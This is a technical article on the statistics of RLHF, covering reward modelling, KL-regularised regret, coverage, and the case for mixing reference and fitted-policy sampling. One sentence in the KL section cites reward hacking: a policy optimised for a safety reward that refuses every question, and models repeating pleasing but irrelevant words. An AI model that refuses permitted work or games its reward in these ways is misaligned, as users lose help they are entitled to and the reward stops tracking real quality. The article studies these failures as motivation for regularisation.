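# Mixed sampling in learning from preference feedback: how a reference distribution limits regret

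## Preference labels, reward models and the reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. The learner fits a reward model, a function that scores each response to a prompt, to these judgements. Further training shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. Each judgement takes time or money to collect, so the choice of which responses to compare matters. A policy is a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Under mixed sampling, the learner draws the responses for comparison from two or more distributions, typically its current best guess at a good policy and a fixed reference policy, which is usually the model before preference training.

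The mathematics comes largely from the study of bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an action, observes feedback about that action alone, and tries to lose as little as possible while it learns. In RLHF, the response is the action and the prompt is the context, which is why the problem is called a "contextual bandit".

### From comparisons to a reward model

A prompt x arrives from a fixed distribution. The learner samples two responses, a and b, and a labeller marks one of them as better. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, allow the labeller to be a person or a scoring model, and nothing in the mathematics depends on which. The usual link between labels and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes a hidden true reward R⋆ such that

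P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(R⋆(x,a) − R⋆(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The running example is a single prompt with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The third response beats the first with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the second with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. So even an unbiased labeller prefers the worst response to the best about 27% of the time.

To estimate the rewards, the learner picks from some class of candidate functions the one that makes the observed labels most probable. This is maximum-likelihood fitting. Writing a⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and a⁻ for the other, the learner maximises

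Σ log σ(R(x,a⁺) − R(x,a⁻))

over all labelled pairs. When the data consist of one pair compared many times, the fitted reward difference is simply the log odds of winning. If the third response beats the first in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimate is ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99, with a standard error of about 0.23. A pair made of the same response twice adds log σ(0) to the sum whatever R is, and so contributes nothing to the fit.

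The likelihood depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of reward, or whether one prompt attracts better answers than another. The learner doesn't need absolute levels to choose among responses to a given prompt.

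Bradley–Terry also rules out cycles in which a tends to beat b, b to beat c, and c to beat a. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study both Bradley–Terry and a general preference model in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. In the general model, the learner directly fits the probability P(x,a,b) that a beats b, subject only to P(x,a,b) + P(x,b,a) = 1, and aims for the equilibrium of a two-player game instead of maximum reward.

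### The KL-regularised objective and its solution

Most of the theory does not ask for the policy with the highest expected reward. It asks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[R⋆(x,a)] − (1/η) E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x))],

where a comes from π, π0 is the reference policy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average under π of log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)). The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability to responses that are rare under π0. A larger η means a weaker penalty. Notation varies here, and one difference can mislead: Chen and colleagues write β for 1/η, whereas Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use the letter η for the penalty weight itself, the inverse of the convention above.

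The penalty is useful in practice because fitted rewards are wrong in places, and optimising hard against them steers the policy towards those errors. Xiong and colleagues give the examples of a policy that maximises a safety reward and tends to refuse every question, and of models that repeat pleasing but irrelevant words. In the regret analyses, the penalty is also part of the objective, so the policy that maximises J counts as optimal even when R⋆ is known exactly.

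That policy has a closed form. For any reward function R, define the Gibbs policy

π_R(a|x) = π0(a|x) exp(ηR(x,a)) / Z_R(x), with Z_R(x) = Σ π0(a|x) exp(ηR(x,a)), the sum running over responses.

Taking logarithms gives R = (1/η)[log(π_R/π0) + log Z_R]. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt makes π0 cancel:

E[R(x,a)] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π0) = (1/η) log Z_R(x) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_R).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_R. So the Gibbs policy π_R is the unique maximiser, and its value is (1/η) log Z_R. Adding a constant c(x) to the rewards multiplies the numerator and denominator of the Gibbs policy by the same factor, so the ambiguity in Bradley–Terry does not affect the policy. Some papers still remove the constant for convenience. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*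 (Kang, 2026) subtracts from each reward its mean under π0.

In the running example let π0 = (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) and η = 5. The factors exp(ηR⋆) are 1, 12.2 and 148.4.

| Response | True reward | π0 | π0 × exp(ηR⋆) | Optimal policy π⋆ | π⋆/π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.259 | 0.29 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1.096 | 0.315 | 3.5 |
| Third | 1 | 0.01 | 1.484 | 0.426 | 42.6 |

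The optimal value is ln(3.481)/5 ≈ 0.249. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.055. A policy that always gives the third response gets the full reward of 1, but a penalty of ln(100)/5 ≈ 0.921 reduces its score to 0.079, only slightly above the reference policy's.

The best response is thus rare in reference data but common under the optimal policy. Two draws from π0 pair the third response with the first only 1.8% of the time, so collecting the hundred comparisons used in the estimate above would take about 5,600 pairs. Two draws from π⋆ do so 22% of the time, so about 450 pairs would be enough, but sampling from π⋆ requires already knowing the rewards.

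### Two jobs for one policy

The reference policy π0 anchors the objective, since the penalty is zero at π0. It can also supply responses for labelling. These two roles are independent, and procedures combine them differently. Kang's offline learner samples every response from π0. His online learner samples from π0 in the first round and then draws both responses from the fitted policy, the Gibbs policy of the current reward estimate, so π0 is only an anchor after the first round. This sampling is greedy, with no bonus for uncertain responses. Wu and colleagues draw one response from the fitted policy and one from π0 in every round. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses π0 for a first batch of data and the fitted policy for a second.

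Anchoring has a consequence for sampling even where π0 supplies no data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then exp(ηR) lies between 1 and e^η, and so does its average Z_R. Wu and colleagues conclude that every Gibbs policy satisfies

e^(−η) ≤ π_R(a|x)/π0(a|x) ≤ e^η.

The fitted policy gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, but this guarantee weakens quickly as η grows. With η = 5, a badly wrong reward estimate can reduce the third response's probability to roughly 1 in 15,000.

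### Regret, and who is charged

When a learner outputs one policy at the end, its suboptimality gap is J(π⋆) − J(π). By the identity above, the gap equals (1/η) E[KL(π ‖ π⋆)], as Kang notes, so it measures the distance between the learned distribution and the optimal one. When the learner commits to a policy π_t in each of T rounds, its regret is the sum

Regret(T) = Σ [J(π⋆) − J(π_t)].

In the example, a learner that never moves from π0 loses 0.249 − 0.055 = 0.194 per round, and its regret grows in proportion to T. A useful guarantee limits regret to growth like √T or log T, so the average loss per round tends to zero. The two measures are related because a policy picked at random from the T rounds has an expected gap of Regret(T)/T.

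Classical bandit theory has no KL penalty. Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, define regret as the summed difference between the reward of the best action and the reward of the action taken. Even π⋆ has an expected reward of only 0.584 in the example, so by this definition it loses 0.416 every round. A logarithmic bound on KL-regularised regret neither contradicts nor improves on a √T bound on ordinary regret, because the two kinds of regret are measured against different targets.

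Kang considers a third quantity, temperature-zero regret, which depends only on the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. Suppose the learner estimates the rewards as 0, 0.5 and 0.8. It ranks the responses correctly, so its temperature-zero regret is zero, but its Gibbs policy gives the third response probability 0.21 instead of 0.43, for a KL-regularised gap of about 0.02. Kang proves that cumulative temperature-zero regret stays bounded under greedy online learning, whereas the known bound on KL-regularised regret is of order log T. The proof requires the strong condition that, in every candidate reward function, the best response leads the others by a fixed margin.

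A comparison involves two responses, which raises a question that ordinary bandits do not have. The literature on dueling bandits, where feedback consists only of pairwise preferences, usually charges for both. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) gives the formulas for a pair with utilities u₁ and u₂ when the best available utility is u⋆:

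average regret = u⋆ − (u₁ + u₂)/2, and weak regret = u⋆ − max(u₁, u₂).

Average regret suits cases such as clinical trials, where the inferior option does harm. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) calls it strong regret and traces it to Yue and Joachims in 2009. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) assume a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other more often than not. Strong regret is zero only if both options shown are the winner, while weak regret is zero if either is. The choice of measure changes what is achievable. For N options, their algorithm has expected weak regret of order N², constant in time, while its strong-regret version has an additional N log T term.

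Minimizing strong regret is also in tension with learning, because a learner can reach zero only by comparing the winner with itself, which yields no information. The strong-regret policy in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) compares its candidate with itself once it has found a reliable one.

Much RLHF theory does not count the loss from either pairing rule in the regret. Wu and colleagues' algorithm draws the second response from π0 in every round, but its regret counts only the fitted policy. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) also defines regret by the learned policy alone. The omitted loss can be large. If the fitted policy in the running example has already reached π⋆, its regret is zero from then on, but each reference response has an expected shortfall of 0.194 in KL-regularised value. Averaged over the pair, that is 97 units of loss per thousand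 rounds. Leaving this out is reasonable if only paid labellers see the comparisons, but if the comparisons run on live users, a logarithmic bound omits a loss that grows linearly with the number of rounds.

### Coverage

A reward estimate can be accurate on average over reference data and still be wrong about responses that the reference policy seldom produces. Coverage coefficients bound how much the error can grow. The simpler kind uses probability ratios. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) defines it for a whole class of policies and for the optimal policy alone:

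C = sup π(a|x)/π0(a|x) over all policies π in the class, prompts and responses; C(π⋆) = sup π⋆(a|x)/π0(a|x) over prompts and responses.

If the squared error of the fitted reward averages e under π0, then by reweighting it averages at most C·e under any policy in the class. In the example, C is 100 when the class contains every policy, because one of them always gives the third response, while C(π⋆) is only 42.6. C(π⋆) is often the relevant number. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the optimal policy alone as both necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed dataset under this objective.

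The other kind looks at reward functions. Zhao and colleagues define D² as the smallest number such that, for every prompt, response and pair of candidate rewards R and R′,

[R(x,a) − R′(x,a)]² ≤ D² · E[(R − R′)²],

with the expectation over prompts and responses from π0. That version suits numerical ratings. For comparisons they subtract a per-prompt constant b(x) inside the square on the left and replace the expectation on the right by the variance under π0, averaged over prompts, since a per-prompt shift is invisible in the labels.

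D² depends on how the candidate rewards relate the responses to one another. If any three rewards are possible, two candidates may differ only on the third response, and D² = 1/0.01 = 100. If the learner instead knows that the rewards are proportional to (0, 0.5, 1) but doesn't know their scale, ratings of the second response also give information about the third, and D² falls to 1/(0.09 × 0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 31. For rewards linear in d features, Zhao and colleagues note that a suitably designed π0 reduces D² to order d. However, a language model's reference policy comes from earlier training and isn't designed for this purpose.

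Neither coefficient dominates the other. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) constructs one linear problem in which D² for the optimal policy is of order d times C(π⋆), and another in which D² stays constant while C(π⋆) can be arbitrarily large. So a guarantee in terms of D² can be much stronger or somewhat weaker than one in terms of C, depending on the reward class.

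### What the learner must assume, and how it measures what it has left to learn

All these coefficients rely on realisability, the assumption that R⋆ (or, in the general model, the true preference function) belongs to the class the learner fits. Without it, maximum likelihood selects the candidate that best matches the truth on the pairs the sampler produces, so the answer depends on the sampler. The class must also be of manageable size, because most of the bounds contain log N, where N is the number of candidate functions or, for an infinite class, the number needed to approximate all of them to a given accuracy.

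Size alone does not determine how hard exploration is. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, give an extreme case: the actions are the points between 0 and 1, exactly one of them pays a reward of 1, and all are equally likely to be the one. Every action tried yields nothing and reveals almost nothing about the rest, so every algorithm has expected regret T. They introduced the eluder dimension to capture how well past observations predict the value of untried actions. Wang and colleagues use a version suited to comparisons. With Δ = R − R′ for two candidate rewards, the uncertainty of a new pair (a, b) at prompt x is

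U = sup |Δ(x,a) − Δ(x,b)| / √(λ + Σ [Δ(xᵢ,aᵢ) − Δ(xᵢ,bᵢ)]²),

where the supremum runs over pairs of candidates, the sum runs over past comparisons and λ is a small positive constant. U is large when two candidates agree on all past data and disagree about the new pair. The eluder dimension is the largest total of min(1, U²) that any sequence of T comparisons could produce.

The rating version is easy to compute for three responses with unrestricted rewards between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, a response already rated n times has U² = 1/(1 + n). Over 300 rounds, the worst sequence rates each response 100 times, so the total of U² is 3 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) ≈ 15.6. This total grows like 3 log T and does not depend on π0. Unlike coverage, which describes one sampler, the eluder dimension describes the worst order in which data could arrive from any sampler. It can be very large for rich classes of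 functions.

Information gain, finally, is a Bayesian measure and applies to a single observation. Let the learner hold a probability distribution over which action A⋆ is best, and let H be the entropy of that distribution, a measure of its spread. In Russo and Van Roy's definition the information gain of action a in round t is

g_t(a) = I_t(A⋆; Y_a) = E[H_t − H_{t+1} | action a],

the mutual information between the best action and the observation Y_a, or equivalently the expected fall in entropy. For comparisons, the action is the choice of a pair. Suppose the learner in the running example knows the first two rewards and thinks it equally likely that the third response is worth 1 or 0. It lacks one bit: whether the third response or the second is best. Comparing the third with the second gains about 0.044 bits in expectation, and comparing the third with the first about 0.041. Comparing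 the first with the second gains nothing, because the outcome has the same probability under both hypotheses. Yet among pairs from π0 that contain two different responses, 89% are of exactly this kind.

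## Why one sampling distribution is not enough

A learner that collects all its comparisons from one distribution has two natural choices: the reference policy π0, which exists from the start, and the fitted policy, which changes as labels arrive. Reference data include every response that π0 can produce but contain little information about rare responses, and the best responses may be rare. Data from the fitted policy concentrate on responses that look good, so the learner may stop sampling a good response that looked bad early on.

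### Reference data only

In the running example, two draws from π0 pair the first response with the third about a twelfth as often as two draws from π⋆ do. Estimating the reward difference between these responses with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 2,000 direct comparisons, which requires sampling about 113,000 pairs from π0 or 9,200 from π⋆. Halving the standard error quadruples both figures, so π0 still requires about twelve times as many pairs as π⋆.

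Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that no estimator can avoid this multiplicative cost in the worst case. They consider policies of the form

π_θ(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x) exp(θ·φ(x,a)),

where φ is a known vector of d features and θ·φ plays the part of η times the reward. The true parameter θ⋆ has norm at most B. They measure coverage by variances: the coverage of π⋆ by a sampler π is the smallest number C such that, for every linear function of the features, the variance under π⋆ is at most C times the variance under π. It never exceeds the largest probability ratio. In the running example, with a separate feature for each response, π0 covers π⋆ with C ≈ 25, against a largest ratio of 42.6. Their theorems use the local coverage C(r), the worst value over all samplers whose parameters lie within distance r of θ⋆. It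 is at most e^(2r). In what follows, C without an argument means C(B), which allows for the worst starting policy in the class.

The lower bound applies to any method that learns from n labelled pairs, with both responses in each pair drawn from π0. For the worst θ⋆, the method's expected error in θ is at least of order √(C/n), ignoring factors of the dimension. An error of ε therefore requires at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons.

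The proof uses a skewed reference policy π0 that gives one common response probability 1 − m and splits the remaining m equally among d rare responses. The optimal policy is nearly uniform. Half of the rare responses are better than the other half by a small amount, of order τ on the scale of θ, and the learner has to find out which. The proof uses a large set of patterns of better and worse responses, any two of which differ in a constant fraction of places, so identifying the right one requires information of order d. Each comparison provides at most mτ², because most pairs consist of the common response twice. As long as nmτ² stays below order d, the learner is likely to pick a wrong pattern, so differences as large as τ = √(d/(mn)) can go undetected. In this construction C is of order d/m, so τ is of order √(C/n). With B = 8 and ten rare responses, their total probability under π0 is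 0.9%, and C is about 1,100.

The sample requirement C/ε² contains a square because ε measures error in θ. In the same construction, the KL divergence between the optimal and the learned policy is of order C/n, so reducing it to a target δ takes on the order of C/δ samples. Both requirements grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient C.

Label noise is only part of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) proves a related lower bound for learners that query numerical rewards. The first part of the bound, which holds even when the rewards have no noise, shows that on hard problems the regret of any method that queries only responses from a fixed base distribution at first falls no faster than logarithmically as the budget grows. An on-policy method, which queries responses from its current policy, can already achieve a polynomial rate at these budgets.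 With larger budgets, the fixed sampler reaches the same polynomial rate, but its constant factor is exponential in a power of 1/ρ, where ρ is a parameter of the problem, while the on-policy factor is only polynomial in 1/ρ. Fixed sampling therefore does not worsen the exponent for a fixed problem with an unlimited budget, but it can make the budget needed to reach the polynomial rate impractically large.

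### Current policy only: how a learner gets stuck

Drawing both responses from the fitted policy removes the waste if the estimate is roughly right, but an early mistake can be hard to correct. Suppose the first informative pair in the running example contains the third response and the first, and the labeller prefers the first, which happens 27% of the time. Maximum likelihood with rewards confined to [0, 1] then assigns the first response a reward of 1 and the third a reward of 0. With η = 5, the fitted policy produces the third response about once in 7,000 pairs, compared with once in 50 under the reference policy. The learner therefore rarely gets the comparisons of the third response that it needs to correct its mistake.

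*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a lower bound for online DPO. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. It writes the reward as (1/η) log(π/π0) and maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood over π. The online version draws each new pair from the latest policy. Xie and colleagues show that for two responses and any η above about 11.5, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½e^(η/8) rounds has a suboptimality gap of at least 1/8. At η = 100, a penalty weight of 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The reference policy in the proof rarely produces the better response, so the learner may never see it. Offline DPO fails in the same way, so on-policy sampling does not fix poor coverage at the start.

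An obvious remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus for responses whose rewards are still uncertain. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that a bonus can make matters worse when both responses come from the current policy. Their target is VPO, the method that Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, propose. In each round VPO

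1. draws two responses from the current policy and has them labelled;
2. chooses the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood of all labels so far plus a bonus, which is the best KL-regularised value attainable under that reward function, minus the expected reward of a fixed calibration policy;
3. adopts the Gibbs policy of that reward function.

The calibration policy is included because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of reward. Without it, the learner could increase the bonus just by adding a constant to every reward.

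Li and Yan's example has a single prompt and three responses. Response a₀ has reward 1, and a₁ and a₂ have reward 0. The reference policy and the first policy that VPO uses are both uniform. The calibration policy gives a₀ more than half of its probability. Candidate rewards lie between 0 and r_max, with ηr_max at least 3.

The first pair excludes a₀ with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. When this happens, the only label compares a₁ with a₂, and the likelihood depends only on the difference between their rewards. The bonus alone therefore determines the reward of a₀. The calibration policy already produces a₀ most of the time, so a high reward for a₀ would leave little room to improve on that policy, while a high reward for a₁ or a₂ would leave much more. The bonus is therefore largest when a₀ has reward 0 and the better of the other two has reward r_max, regardless of the labels so far and the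 bonus's positive weight. The resulting policy gives a₀ a probability of at most 1/(2 + e^(ηr_max)).

The next pair is then very likely to consist of a₁ and a₂ again, which leads to the same fit. The probability that a₀ is still missing after t rounds is at least

(4/9) (1 − e^(−ηr_max))^(2(t−1)),

and this stays above 4/(9e) ≈ 0.16 for all t up to ½e^(ηr_max). Throughout that time, Li and Yan prove, the gap is at least 1/2. With r_max = 1 and η = 5 the period lasts 74 rounds. If the labels between a₁ and a₂ come out even, the optimal value is 0.783, VPO's policy scores −0.074, and the gap is about 0.86. With η = 50 the period is about 2.6 × 10²¹ rounds.

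The problem here is a mismatch between the bonus and the sampler, not poor reference coverage, since π0 is uniform and produces the best response a third of the time. The bonus favours a₁ and a₂ because their rewards relative to a₀ are uncertain, but comparing a₁ with a₂ does not reduce that uncertainty. After the same unlucky start, a learner with no bonus and a mild preference for small rewards would do better. It would rank a₀ between the other two, and as their labels evened out it would keep sampling a₀ about a third of the time.

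Cen and colleagues prove that VPO's regret grows no faster than √T when rewards are linear in d features, which is compatible with Li and Yan's example. For reward parameters of norm at most 1, their bound is of order e^(2+η)√(κdT), where κ is the largest ratio of the calibration policy to π0. With η = 5, three features and κ = 1, the bound falls below T, the regret from losing one unit every round, only after about 3.6 million rounds. Li and Yan's example shows that a better proof could not remove the exponential factor, because the algorithm actually incurs that much regret.

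### When the current policy improves its own data

Against these failures stands a positive theorem. Kim and colleagues study DPO in batches with no bonus at all. The first batch comes from π0. Each later batch comes from the policy fitted to the batch before it, and earlier batches play no further part. If one batch brings the estimate closer to θ⋆, the next policy resembles π⋆ more, its coverage improves, and the same number of labels gives a smaller error. Let r_k be a bound on the distance between the estimate and θ⋆ before batch k. With high probability the new distance is at most r_{k+1}, where

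r²_{k+1} = ξ · C(r_k),

and ξ is inversely proportional to the batch size, up to a logarithm.

With the general bound C(r) = e^(2r), a starting distance of 5, and batches just large enough for the first to halve the distance, ξ ≈ 0.00028. If the sampling distribution is updated after each batch, the guaranteed distance falls from 5 to 2.5, then to 0.21, 0.021 and 0.017, where it stays. If all four batches come from π0, the coverage factor remains e^10 ≈ 22,000, and pooling them reduces the guaranteed distance only to about 1.25. By this formula, a learner restricted to π0 would need about 21,000 batches to reach 0.017.

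For rewards of constant size, Kim and colleagues derive the total number of comparisons needed for an error of ε in θ, up to logarithms and factors of the dimension:

- **offline:** at least C/ε²;
- **on-policy:** the larger of B²/ε² and C·ln(B/ε), spread over about ln(B/ε) batches.

The on-policy learner's total includes the coverage term C once per batch, and the number of batches grows only logarithmically with the accuracy. This has been called an exponential separation in overhead, which is accurate for the factor that multiplies C, since that factor is ln(1/ε) for the on-policy learner and 1/ε² otherwise. The total saving is smaller, because both totals grow like 1/ε² once ε is small. The advantage then settles at a factor of C/B², which is about 17 for C = 1,100 and B = 8.

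Equal batches also use more labels than necessary. The batch size needed to shrink the distance by a given factor is proportional to C(r)/r², which is large at the start, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the required precision is high. If C(r) grows somewhat faster than r², the batches can shrink geometrically until one large final batch, so the total number of labels is on the order of the first batch plus the last.

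The theorem holds only for batch sizes above a threshold proportional to C, so it is consistent with the lower bounds. In the example of Xie and colleagues, the threshold is exponential in η because the reference policy rarely produces the better response. Kim and colleagues accept that any learner starting from π0 must first collect enough data to pass the threshold, and their result describes what happens afterwards.

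Li and Yan's example differs from the theorem's setting in two further ways, since VPO has a bonus and refits after every pair. Ten pairs from the uniform reference policy would miss a₀ with probability (4/9)^10 ≈ 0.0003, so a modest first batch would nearly always prevent the failure. Even without the bonus, the theorem would give no guarantee within the period of failure, because its threshold also contains a factor 1/λ, where λ is the smallest variance of any direction in feature space under π⋆. In this example π⋆ gives a₁ and a₂ a probability of only 1/(e^η + 2) each, so 1/λ is of order e^η. With r_max = 1, VPO's failure lasts for ½e^η comparisons, and the theorem requires a first batch larger than that.

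The constants are also large. When B = η, the threshold includes the constant 52e⁴ ≈ 2,800 before any factor for coverage or dimension. The theorem explains why on-policy data can become more informative from batch to batch, but it is a poor guide to how many labels to collect. It also gives the learner no way to check whether it has passed the threshold, since C depends on the unknown θ⋆. A learner that starts with too small a batch may settle on a wrong answer with no sign of the error in its own data.

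### What a mixture adds

A mixture lets the learner concentrate on promising responses without losing the others. Let π̂ be the fitted policy, and draw responses from

q = (1 − α)·π̂ + α·π0, with α between 0 and 1.

Both terms are non-negative, so q is at least as large as each of them. For every response,

π̂(a|x)/q(a|x) ≤ 1/(1 − α) and π0(a|x)/q(a|x) ≤ 1/α.

Let e(x,a) be any non-negative error, such as the squared error of the fitted reward. Reweighting gives

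E_π̂[e] ≤ E_q[e]/(1 − α) and E_π0[e] ≤ E_q[e]/α.

If the error is small on the data the learner collects, it is therefore also small under both components. For a third policy π whose probabilities are at most C times those of π0, the error is at most C/α times the error under q, however bad π̂ is.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, but the expected squared error of those differences under π0 is still at most 1/α times the error under q. Let Δ be the error in the fitted reward. If the learner draws the two responses independently from q, the expected squared error of a reward difference is 2·Var_q(Δ). A variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any constant, so Var_q(Δ) is at least α times the variance under π0. Applying the ratio argument to pairs gives a looser factor of 1/α², because both responses come from π0 with probability only α². Pairs with one response from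 each component account for the gap between the two factors.

The table gives the largest ratio of π⋆ to the sampling distribution for the running example. In the second column, the fitted policy already equals π⋆. In the third column, the learner wrongly estimates the rewards as 1, 1 and 0.

| Sampler | Fitted policy equals π⋆ | Fitted policy badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 42.6 | 42.6 |
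| Fitted only | 1 | about 6,260 |
| Mixture, α = 0.1 | 1.11 | about 400 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 1.95 | about 85 |

Drawing a tenth of the data from the reference policy worsens coverage by about 11% when the estimate is right and improves it more than fifteenfold when the estimate is wrong. However, the reference policy limits this protection. When the estimate is wrong, the ratio can't fall below 42.6 for any α. Kim and colleagues propose a half-and-half sampler that replaces π0 with a distribution designed for coverage.

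A mixture also ends the deadlock in Li and Yan's example. With α = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, every draw produces a₀ with probability at least 1/30. The probability that a₀ stays missing for 74 more rounds is below 0.7% for any η, because the reference part of the mixture does not depend on the fitted rewards. Once a₀ has been compared with another response, the likelihood depends on its reward, so the bonus alone no longer determines its fitted reward. Li and Yan instead replace the second draw with one from the previous policy.

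### The price when every reference draw counts

Reference responses are usually worse than those of a good fitted policy, so α should be small if users see the responses. To estimate how small, we can drop constants and the factor log N for the size of the reward class, and assume that each reference draw loses about one unit of reward.

Over T rounds the learner makes about αT reference draws, which cost αT. These draws also guarantee the accuracy of the estimate. The squared reward error under π0 is of order 1/(αT), so under any policy that π0 covers with coefficient C it is at most of order C/(αT). In the classical setting without a KL penalty, a learner that trusts its estimates loses an amount proportional to the reward error itself, √(C/(αT)) per round. The total regret is

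αT + T·√(C/(αT)) = αT + √(CT/α).

The first term rises with α and the second falls. They are equal at α = (C/T)^(1/3), where both are C^(1/3)T^(2/3). Using the accuracy available in each round, instead of the final accuracy, only doubles the second term. With C = 100 and a million rounds, α is about 4.6% and the regret is of order 46,000. If C is unknown, setting α = T^(−1/3) still gives regret that grows like T^(2/3), but the second term then has a factor of √C instead of C^(1/3).

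Under the KL-regularised objective, small errors cost less. The gap of a fitted policy is (1/η) times its KL divergence from π⋆, and log(π̂/π⋆) equals ηΔ up to a constant for each prompt. Expanding the divergence for small Δ gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≈ (η/2)·Var(Δ),

with the variance over responses to the same prompt. The loss grows with the square of the error because π⋆ maximises J, and J is flat near its maximum. In the running example, estimating the third reward as 0.8 instead of 1 costs 0.020, while estimating it as 0.9 costs 0.006. Half the error costs less than a third as much.

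The per-round loss is now of order ηC/(αT), and the total becomes

αT + T·ηC/(αT) = αT + ηC/α.

The two terms balance at α = √(ηC/T), which gives regret of order √(ηCT). For η = 5 and the same C and T, α is about 2.2% and the regret is about 22,000, measured against π⋆ instead of the single best response. Summing the loss round by round adds a factor of log T to the second term. If the learner doesn't know ηC and sets α = T^(−1/2), the second term grows in proportion to ηC instead of √(ηC).

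These rates depend on whether the reference draws count towards regret. If only paid labellers see those draws and regret covers only the fitted policy, the term αT disappears and α can stay at one half. The classical rate then improves from T^(2/3) to √T, and the KL-regularised rate from √T to log T.

Both calculations give upper bounds for a cautious learner, but they are pessimistic because they assume that only reference draws improve accuracy, and they apply the full coefficient C in every round. The table shows that this assumption holds only while the fitted policy is badly wrong. Once the fitted policy is close to π⋆, its own draws cover π⋆ with a ratio near 1, and further reference draws add regret but little accuracy. A learner that stops drawing from π0 at that point incurs the regret from poor coverage only until then, rather than in all T rounds.

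## Sampling in two rounds: the reference policy first, the fitted policy second

In Two-stage Mixed-Policy Sampling, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in November 2024, the learner samples from the reference policy π0 until its reward estimate is accurate enough to make the fitted policy a good sampler. It then samples only from the fitted policy.

### The algorithm

With numerical ratings, the learner proceeds as follows:

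1. It draws m prompts, samples one response to each from π0, and collects a noisy rating of each response.
2. It fits a first reward function R̂₀ to these ratings by least squares.
3. It computes the Gibbs policy π̂₀, proportional to π0 exp(ηR̂₀).
4. It draws n new prompts, samples one response to each from π̂₀, and collects ratings. The policy π̂₀ stays fixed throughout this stage.
5. It fits a second reward function R̂ to all m + n ratings.
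6. It outputs the Gibbs policy π̂ of R̂.

With preference labels, the learner samples two responses to each prompt in steps 1 and 4, both from that step's policy, and a labeller marks the better one. The learner then uses maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model instead of least squares.

The algorithm has no bonus for uncertainty, and the policy changes only once, between the two batches of labels. Zhao and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because collecting human feedback while updating a language model is expensive. By their count, the hybrid method of Xiong and colleagues, which adds a second player that explores, needs on the order of A online rounds when there are A possible responses.

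### How many labels are enough, and how many are necessary

Let rewards lie between 0 and B, let N be the covering number of the reward class, and let δ be a small failure probability. For ratings, Zhao and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 5δ the output policy has a suboptimality gap of order ε when

m is of order η²D²B² log(N/δ) and n is of order (η/ε)B² log(N/δ).

For preference labels, e^B replaces B² in both expressions, and D² is the centred version of the coverage coefficient. In either case, coverage affects only the first stage. The target accuracy mainly affects the second stage and has only a weak effect on the first, through the logarithm.

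They also prove a lower bound. On the hardest problem of a given size, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N

labels. The proof uses M equally likely prompts with two responses each. One response is better than the other by a small amount c, and the learner has to find out which one separately for each prompt. There are 2^M possible reward functions, so log N is proportional to M. After T labels each prompt has received about T/M of them, and each label carries information of order c², so the learner is still guessing on many prompts unless T is at least of order M/c².

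The gap between guessing and the optimal policy depends on the KL penalty. If ηc is below about 1, the optimal policy is close to even between the two responses, and the gap is only about ηc². A gap of ε then corresponds to c of order √(ε/η), which gives T of order ηM/ε. If ηc is larger, the optimal policy strongly favours the better response and the gap is about c, which gives the classical M/ε². The KL penalty therefore improves the rate only when ε is below roughly 1/η. In the running example that threshold is 0.2, and at ε = 0.01, ηM/ε is 500 and M/ε² is 10,000.

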